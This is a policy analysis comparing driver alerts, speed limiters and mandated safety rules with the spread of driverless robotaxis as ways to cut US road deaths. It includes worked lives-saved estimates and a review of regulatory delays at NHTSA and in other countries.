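Other developments since 2023 are mixed. Half of all road deaths happen in the dark, so the forecast depends on how well the systems work at night. Axios reports that AAA found improvements by 2025 in braking for pedestrians after dark, though models still differed a lot. However, older cars are staying on the road longer, which slows the spread of these systems.

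Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the death toll for the first half of 2026 was the lowest for any half-year since 2015, with a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. This is weak evidence for the forecast, because the toll was just as low in 2015, when very few cars had these systems.

### How fast driverless driving is growing

Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to Sherwood News, and 250,000 in April 2025. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 in March 2026. In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, outlined a path to a million a week before the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In mid-November Waymo was still reporting "over half a million", so it looks likely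 to miss that target.

Miles are more useful than rides for estimating lives saved. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Waymo's driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million a week in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million by 24 November. At that growth rate, weekly mileage would more than double in a year. Six million miles a week is about 312 million a year, or just under 0.01% of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive annually.

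Unlike other equipment, robotaxis can spread without waiting for car owners to trade in their vehicles. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in early November, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Each therefore covers about 78,000 miles a year, compared with about 11,000 for the average American vehicle, so one robotaxi can take over the driving of about seven private cars. Waymo does need depots, permission from each state, and enough passengers to keep the cars busy.

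Forecasts for cars that private buyers could own are much less reliable. Naumann and colleagues list several. Some manufacturers expected to sell highly automated cars by 2020 and fully automated ones by 2022, which did not happen. In 2022, Litman expected half of new vehicles to be autonomous by 2045. In 2018, Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues thought that cars at level 3 or higher would not reach 66% of the market until 2050. If private self-driving cars go on sale, they will spread only as fast as people replace their old cars, and HLDI expects it to be decades before most vehicles drive themselves.

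### A worked comparison

Suppose that a speed warning is present in 10% of US driving and prevents 5% of the deaths it could address. About 12,000 people a year die in speeding-related crashes:

12,000 × 10% × 5% = 60 lives a year

Now suppose that driverless cars prevent 80% of the deaths that would have occurred in the driving they replace. There are about 38,000 road deaths a year, so replacing all driving would save 30,400 lives. To save 60, driverless cars would need this share of all miles:

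60 ÷ 30,400 = 0.2%, or about 6.5 billion miles a year

That is 21 times the distance Waymo drove at its November pace. Covering it would take about 83,000 robotaxis at 78,000 miles per vehicle, or 0.5% of a year's car sales.

Both effectiveness estimates are uncertain. The 5% is a guess, and could describe a warning that prevents 10% of deaths while it is on but that drivers leave on only half the time. The 80% is roughly Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, not deaths. If driverless cars instead prevented 68% of deaths, the reduction IIHS found in crashes serious enough to report to the police, they would need 7.7 billion miles rather than 6.5 billion.

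The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Lives the alert or limiter saves a year | Driverless miles needed to match it | Multiple of Waymo's late-2026 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 6.5 billion | 21 |
| The warning is present in 50% of driving | 300 | 33 billion | 104 |
| The warning prevents 1% of deaths, not 5% | 12 | 1.3 billion | 4 |
| A limiter that prevents 20% replaces the warning | 240 | 26 billion | 84 |
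| Drivers in half the speeding deaths ignore the warning | 30 | 3.3 billion | 10 |
| Driverless cars prevent 50% of deaths, not 80% | 60 | 10.4 billion | 33 |
| Half of driverless miles are empty or extra trips | 60 | 13 billion | 42 |

The warning could easily save far fewer people than estimated, because the worst speeders may ignore it. If drunk or reckless drivers account for half the deaths and ignore the warning, it saves 30 people instead of 60. If they account for 80%, it saves 12, and Waymo would need only about four times its present mileage to save as many. A limiter that drivers can't switch off doesn't have this problem, which is why it does so much better in the table.

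Driverless cars have a similar weakness. If the fastest drivers are slow to switch, robotaxis will replace driving that is safer than average, so they would prevent fewer than 80% of the deaths expected if average drivers drove the same miles. Empty trips between fares replace no human driving.

These figures hold the warning's share of driving fixed, but both measures would be growing. The US has no rule requiring the warning in every new car. If such a rule put it in every new car from the start of 2028, the warning's share of driving would rise by about 5.5 percentage points a year. It would save 33 more lives each year than the year before, until it saved 600 a year. At its November pace, Waymo saves about three lives a year under the same assumptions. The table shows when driverless cars would start to save more lives per year than the warning.

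| Yearly growth in driverless miles | If the warning works on all speeders | If drivers in half the deaths ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2032 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2038 | 2036 |
| 25% | 2050 | 2047 |

The growth rate of driverless miles matters far more than how many speeders ignore the warning. Halving the warning's effect means driverless cars catch up one to three years earlier, while cutting their growth from 100% to 25% a year delays that by 16 years or more. Doubling every year is close to Waymo's recent pace, but fast growth is easier from a small base. The warning would also have a head start in total lives saved, so even if driverless miles doubled every year, the totals would not be equal until about 2034.

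Existing driver assistance would be harder for driverless cars to match than a warning that prevents 5% of speeding deaths. The AAA Foundation's best estimate is that existing driver assistance will prevent 5,800 deaths in 2030. To match that, driverless cars would have to do about 19% of all US driving, roughly 2,000 times Waymo's present mileage. Even if that mileage doubled every year, they would not reach that share until late 2037, by which time driver assistance is forecast to prevent nearly 10,000 deaths a year. Automatic braking and steering would probably prevent most of those deaths, since warnings alone have prevented far fewer crashes.

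## What governments require, and whether the two approaches compete

The surest way to get an alert into every new car is to require it by law, and governments differ widely in how quickly they do so. The European Union has required several alerts since 2022. The US Congress ordered two in 2021, but neither requirement has taken effect yet.

### Compulsory alerts in Europe and India

The EU set its deadlines in the General Safety Regulation, which it adopted in 2019. Speed assistance and a drowsiness warning became compulsory on new models in July 2022 and on every new car in July 2024. The same two deadlines for a distraction warning came two years later, in July 2024 and July 2026. Carmakers must also make it easy to connect an alcohol interlock, but the regulation does not require a car to detect alcohol or a child left inside. The next obvious chance to tighten these rules is the evaluation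 the European Commission has promised for 2027.

India chose a much simpler speed warning. Since July 2019, new cars there have had to beep above 80 km/h, and continuously above 120 km/h. The system doesn't use a camera or map to find the local limit, so it can't get that limit wrong, but it also stays silent when someone drives through a village at 70 km/h. India's road deaths have since risen to about 180,000 a year. Traffic has grown too, so the total is weak evidence of whether the warning works.

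### Overdue rules in the United States

Congress usually tells NHTSA to write a rule by a certain date, and carmakers have no duty until the agency does. The 2021 infrastructure law gave NHTSA two such orders on alerts and impaired driving.

The first order was for a rule on children left in cars, due in final form by 15 November 2023. Kids and Car Safety reports in *Hot Car Technology* that NHTSA later set a target of April 2025 for a proposal and missed that too. NHTSA had still not proposed a rule in June 2026, according to the letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The law requires only an alert telling drivers to check the back seat, which carmakers had already agreed to fit by the 2025 model year, so a minimal rule would change little. Blumenthal and the campaigners want NHTSA to require sensors that detect a child.

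The second order, for technology that stops or limits an impaired driver, had a deadline of November 2024. The Dallas Express reports that the law lets NHTSA take up to three more years if no standard can yet meet its requirements, and that carmakers would then typically get two or three years to comply. If NHTSA took all three extra years, the first cars required to have the equipment would arrive between late 2029 and late 2030. In October, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column hostile to the mandate, pointed out that the agency had still issued no regulation.

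Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the impaired-driving rule. In January 2026 Representative Thomas Massie proposed an amendment to a spending bill that would have barred NHTSA from spending money on the rule. The House rejected the amendment 268 to 164. Four Democrats supported it, while 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in voting against it. A separate repeal bill from Representative Scott Perry was still in committee that spring.

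The 2021 law's transport funding was due to run out on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it to 11 December, by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). The law's orders to NHTSA remain in force even if the funding runs out. The replacement bill still matters because Congress tends to put vehicle-safety orders into these large transport laws, as it did in 2012 for rear seat-belt reminders and again in 2021. If the new bill contains no orders on alerts, campaigners may have to wait years for another opportunity.

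The House transport committee approved its version, the BUILD America 250 Act, in late May. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the bill sets federal safety rules for self-driving trucks but not for self-driving cars, which are under a different committee's jurisdiction. A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would direct NHTSA to write rules for the cars.

### Seat-belt reminders and automatic braking

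NHTSA did finish two other rules on driver assistance and warnings, and carmakers have asked for changes to both.

The seat-belt reminder rule of January 2025 gave carmakers until September 2026 to comply for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked for an extra year on each. It argued that its members normally take 24 to 36 months to validate new software on one model, while the rule gave them 15 months to cover all their models. Some cars would also need a new instrument panel. Safety groups had argued earlier that delay would lead to more deaths and that one year was enough for the rear seats, because IIHS tests showed that carmakers could already do it.

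NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) granted the carmakers a delay, moving both dates to September 2028. For the front seats, that is a year later than the trade group's main request. NHTSA concluded that the delay would benefit society overall, but said it could not estimate the benefits and costs. The carmakers' point about testing is reasonable, since a warning full of software faults would annoy drivers into ignoring it. But Congress asked for work on rear-seat reminders in 2012, so carmakers had plenty of notice that a rule like this was coming.

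NHTSA's 2024 automatic braking rule requires more than the systems in most cars on sale when it was written could do. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) lists the main requirements. A car must have a forward collision warning, avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The trade group's president called the final version "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, make cars more expensive and hardly improve safety. The group sued in January 2025.

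The carmakers fit automatic braking to nearly all new cars and say they do not oppose it, but they object to the performance the rule requires. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing". The lawsuit has been on hold since February 2025 while the Department of Transportation reviews the rule. The September 2029 deadline still stands, but in March 2026 the department told the court that it was drafting a two-year extension.

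### What a year of delay costs

There is a simple way to estimate the cost of postponing a rule. Each year's new vehicles are about one-eighteenth of those on American roads and stay in use for about 18 years. If a feature would save 50 lives a year once every vehicle had it, one year's vehicles would save about 50 over their lifetime:

50 × 1/18 × 18 years = 50

Delaying a rule by a year leads to about as many extra deaths as the feature would prevent in one year if every car had it, although those deaths are spread over the next two decades. This is an upper limit, because some carmakers install the equipment before the rule requires it.

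| Rule | Original date | Position in late 2026 | Lives saved a year with every vehicle equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child left in the car | Final rule by November 2023 | No proposal by June | At most 37, with perfect detection |
| Impaired driver | Final rule by November 2024 | No rule | About 6,700, if it catches 80% of drunk drivers and works in 75% of their cars |
| Seat-belt reminder | New cars from September 2026 (front) and 2027 (rear) | Moved to September 2028 | About 50 |
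| Automatic braking | New cars from September 2029 | Two-year extension in preparation | At least 360 |
| Speed warning | None | No federal requirement | Unknown |

On these figures, the seat-belt delay will lead to at most 100 more deaths, and a two-year extension for automatic braking would lead to about 720. NHTSA's lateness on the impaired-driving rule has so far caused fewer deaths than the estimate of 6,700 for each year of delay, because a rule issued on time in 2024 would have required a sensor that nobody could yet build to the necessary accuracy. The delay will start to cause deaths once a good enough sensor exists. If the agency has no rule ready by then, carmakers will get another two or three years on top of the agency's delay.

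### Speed limiters for repeat offenders

States and cities have moved faster on a much narrower measure. They order speed limiters for drivers with a record of speeding, rather than warnings for everyone.

Virginia started the first statewide speed-limiter programme for reckless drivers on 1 July 2026. Boleman (2026) describes the rules in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*. A judge may order a limiter for someone convicted of driving 20 mph over the limit or faster than 85 mph, and must order one for between 60 days and six months if the driver exceeded 100 mph. Street racers can be ordered to use one for up to two years. Drivers must have the limiter installed in every vehicle they own.

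By early November about 100 drivers had a speed limiter, according to Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*. The device stops the car accelerating past the limit but cannot brake. Drivers can override it by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice per trip. Some reported that it had located them on the wrong road, which could cap their speed at 35 mph on a 65 mph highway. One driver got into trouble for tampering. Offenders who could choose between the limiter and a licence that only let them drive to work tended to pick the limiter.

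One hundred drivers over four months are far too few to show an effect on crashes. Washington, D.C. started a similar programme earlier, but Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia* noted in July that the city had released no data on its results. In most earlier trials, drivers went back to speeding after the device was removed, so a 60-day order may slow them down for little more than 60 days.

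Other places have chosen different triggers:

- **Illinois** will require a limiter after two offences in a year, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in June 2026, according to Miletich, in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*.
- **Maryland** planned to start a pilot in October 2026 that runs through 2031.
- **Washington State** passed its law in 2025, but it takes effect only in January 2029.
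- **New York City** can require a limiter after 16 speed-camera tickets in 12 months, under a state law passed in May 2026.

Hurd also lists Georgia, but Boleman reports that its governor vetoed the bill.

New York's design differs most from the others because it relies on cameras and needs no conviction for reckless driving. In *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward*, Sussman (2026) describes the city bill that would start the programme on 26 May 2027. An owner who failed to install the device would be fined $1,500 to $2,500 for the next camera ticket, instead of $50. The state can also cancel a car's registration, but only if it was issued in New York, and 32% of the drivers over the threshold have plates from elsewhere. In late November, 26 council members had not yet signed on to the bill.

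About 18,000 drivers passed the threshold in the year to September 2026, according to Kuntzman (2026) in *Cycle of Rage*, an opinion column that supports the bill. Kuntzman cites city figures showing that drivers with 20 tickets are four times as likely to crash, and those with 25 tickets 15 times as likely. Such a steep jump over five tickets suggests that the higher figure is unreliable, so the lower one is safer to use.

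The United States has about one road death a year for every 7,600 vehicles. If 18,000 vehicles were four times as dangerous as the average, they would account for about nine deaths a year, and limiters that prevented half of these would save four or five people. The city has about one-fortieth of the US population. If the rest of the country had as many such drivers per person, and enough cameras to find them, about 720,000 limiters would save roughly 190 lives a year. That is three times as many as the speed warning in the earlier comparison would save if it covered a tenth of all American driving, or something like 29 million vehicles. Evasion would reduce the figure, perhaps by a lot, as experience with ignition interlocks suggests.

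### Whether self-driving cars crowd out alerts

NHTSA's own regulatory agenda is the strongest evidence that the two approaches compete. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a law firm's analysis of the agenda published in July, counts at least 15 items about self-driving vehicles from NHTSA and the federal truck-safety agency. Sidley writes that other rules, apart from fuel economy, are "taking a back seat". In the first half of the year, NHTSA issued four proposals to adapt its standards to cars without a driver and no proposal for the child rule.

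The count overstates the effort, though. One of the four proposals would exempt cars without manual controls from rules on wipers and defrosters, and another would change where the tyre-pressure label goes. One item on the July agenda concerns sun visors. Writing a test for a passive alcohol sensor is a far bigger job than any of these, so 15 small items may take fewer staff hours than that one test.

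A general turn against regulation could also explain the pattern. If that is the cause, rules that remove duties should advance and rules that add them should stall, whatever kind of car they cover. If self-driving cars are instead drawing attention away from alerts, rules about self-driving should advance whether they add duties or remove them.

| | Removes or postpones duties | Adds duties |
|---|---|---|
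| Self-driving cars | Four proposals in the first half of 2026, with more planned | Safety performance standards at the earliest stage, and a voluntary oversight programme withdrawn |
| Cars with drivers | 14 rules that delete obsolete text finished in June, seat-belt reminders postponed, weaker fuel-economy standards proposed | Child and impaired-driving rules overdue |

The second explanation fits better. The withdrawn programme, AV STEP, would have offered self-driving companies exemptions from some standards in return for reporting and public disclosure, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. AV STEP is an imperfect test, since companies said few of them would join and safety groups disliked a voluntary scheme. There are also exceptions, such as NHTSA's proposal to add rear automatic braking to the technologies it recommends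 to car buyers, though a recommendation is not binding.

An executive order from January 2025 puts this preference into practice by requiring an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten to repeal and to offset the new costs. A breath sensor in every new car would cost billions of dollars a year, and NHTSA would have to find savings of that size elsewhere. Proposals that relax standards for driverless cars don't face these requirements because the department counts them as deregulation. Sidley suggests that they could even help meet the requirements for new rules, in which case the work on self-driving would make an alert rule easier to issue.

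The timing also counts against the idea that work on driverless cars crowded out work on alerts. NHTSA had already missed both deadlines by the end of 2024, when it had less interest in driverless cars. The present administration, which announced its self-driving framework in April 2025, had not yet taken office. In the same period the agency finished the automatic braking rule, nearly finished the seat-belt rule and was drafting AV STEP, so it managed some work on both alerts and driverless cars.

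The two approaches may still compete to some extent. The child rule is the most likely example, because a simple reminder needs no new invention, so the delay is hard to blame on the technology. Records of how many NHTSA staff worked on each rule would settle the question, but the agency doesn't seem to publish them.

The politics are mixed too. Some legislators, such as Senator Ted Cruz, want faster deployment of self-driving cars and also attack equipment mandates. But MADD, the main campaigner for alcohol detection, supported a request by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to put cars without manual controls into commercial service. Legislators in Virginia, Maryland, Illinois and New York passed speed-limiter laws while robotaxis were expanding.

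Zipper's worry that self-driving cars give politicians an excuse to avoid changing streets is harder to test. In July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a bill that "prioritizes motor vehicle travel over bicycle lanes", according to *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026). The temporary extension cut public transport funding by 20% and left highway programmes alone. Wilson attributes none of this to robotaxis, and the administration appears to oppose bike lanes regardless of self-driving cars.

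### Where the two help each other

Alerts and self-driving cars share a good deal of engineering. The radar and cameras behind a collision warning also support automatic braking and partial automation, and a rule requiring automatic braking makes these sensors cheaper by putting them in every new car. Speed warnings, speed limiters and robotaxis can all use the same map of speed limits. But a robotaxi carries far more sensors than a warning needs, and better software for driverless taxis doesn't make a 12-year-old car any safer.

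Test methods may carry over more directly between the two approaches. NHTSA says any future standard for self-driving cars will need objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It needs the same kind of tests for an alcohol sensor and already has them for automatic braking. Its crash-reporting order covers both self-driving cars and partial automation, so the agency can use the same reports in its work on both.

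Regulators seem able to handle both approaches at once. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations working party approved a global regulation for self-driving vehicles, with the support of the EU, the United States, China and Japan. About two weeks later, the EU began requiring a distraction warning on every new car. The UN regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes its own rule.

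Driverless cars also need alerts. When NHTSA reviewed the seat-belt rule, the self-driving industry's trade association asked it to require the rear-belt warning to be visible from the front seats in cars with no driver's seat. NHTSA refused because a robotaxi may have passengers only in the back, who would not see the warning. A front passenger who did see it might not want to tell a stranger to buckle up. The agency is still studying where the warning should go and plans a separate rule.
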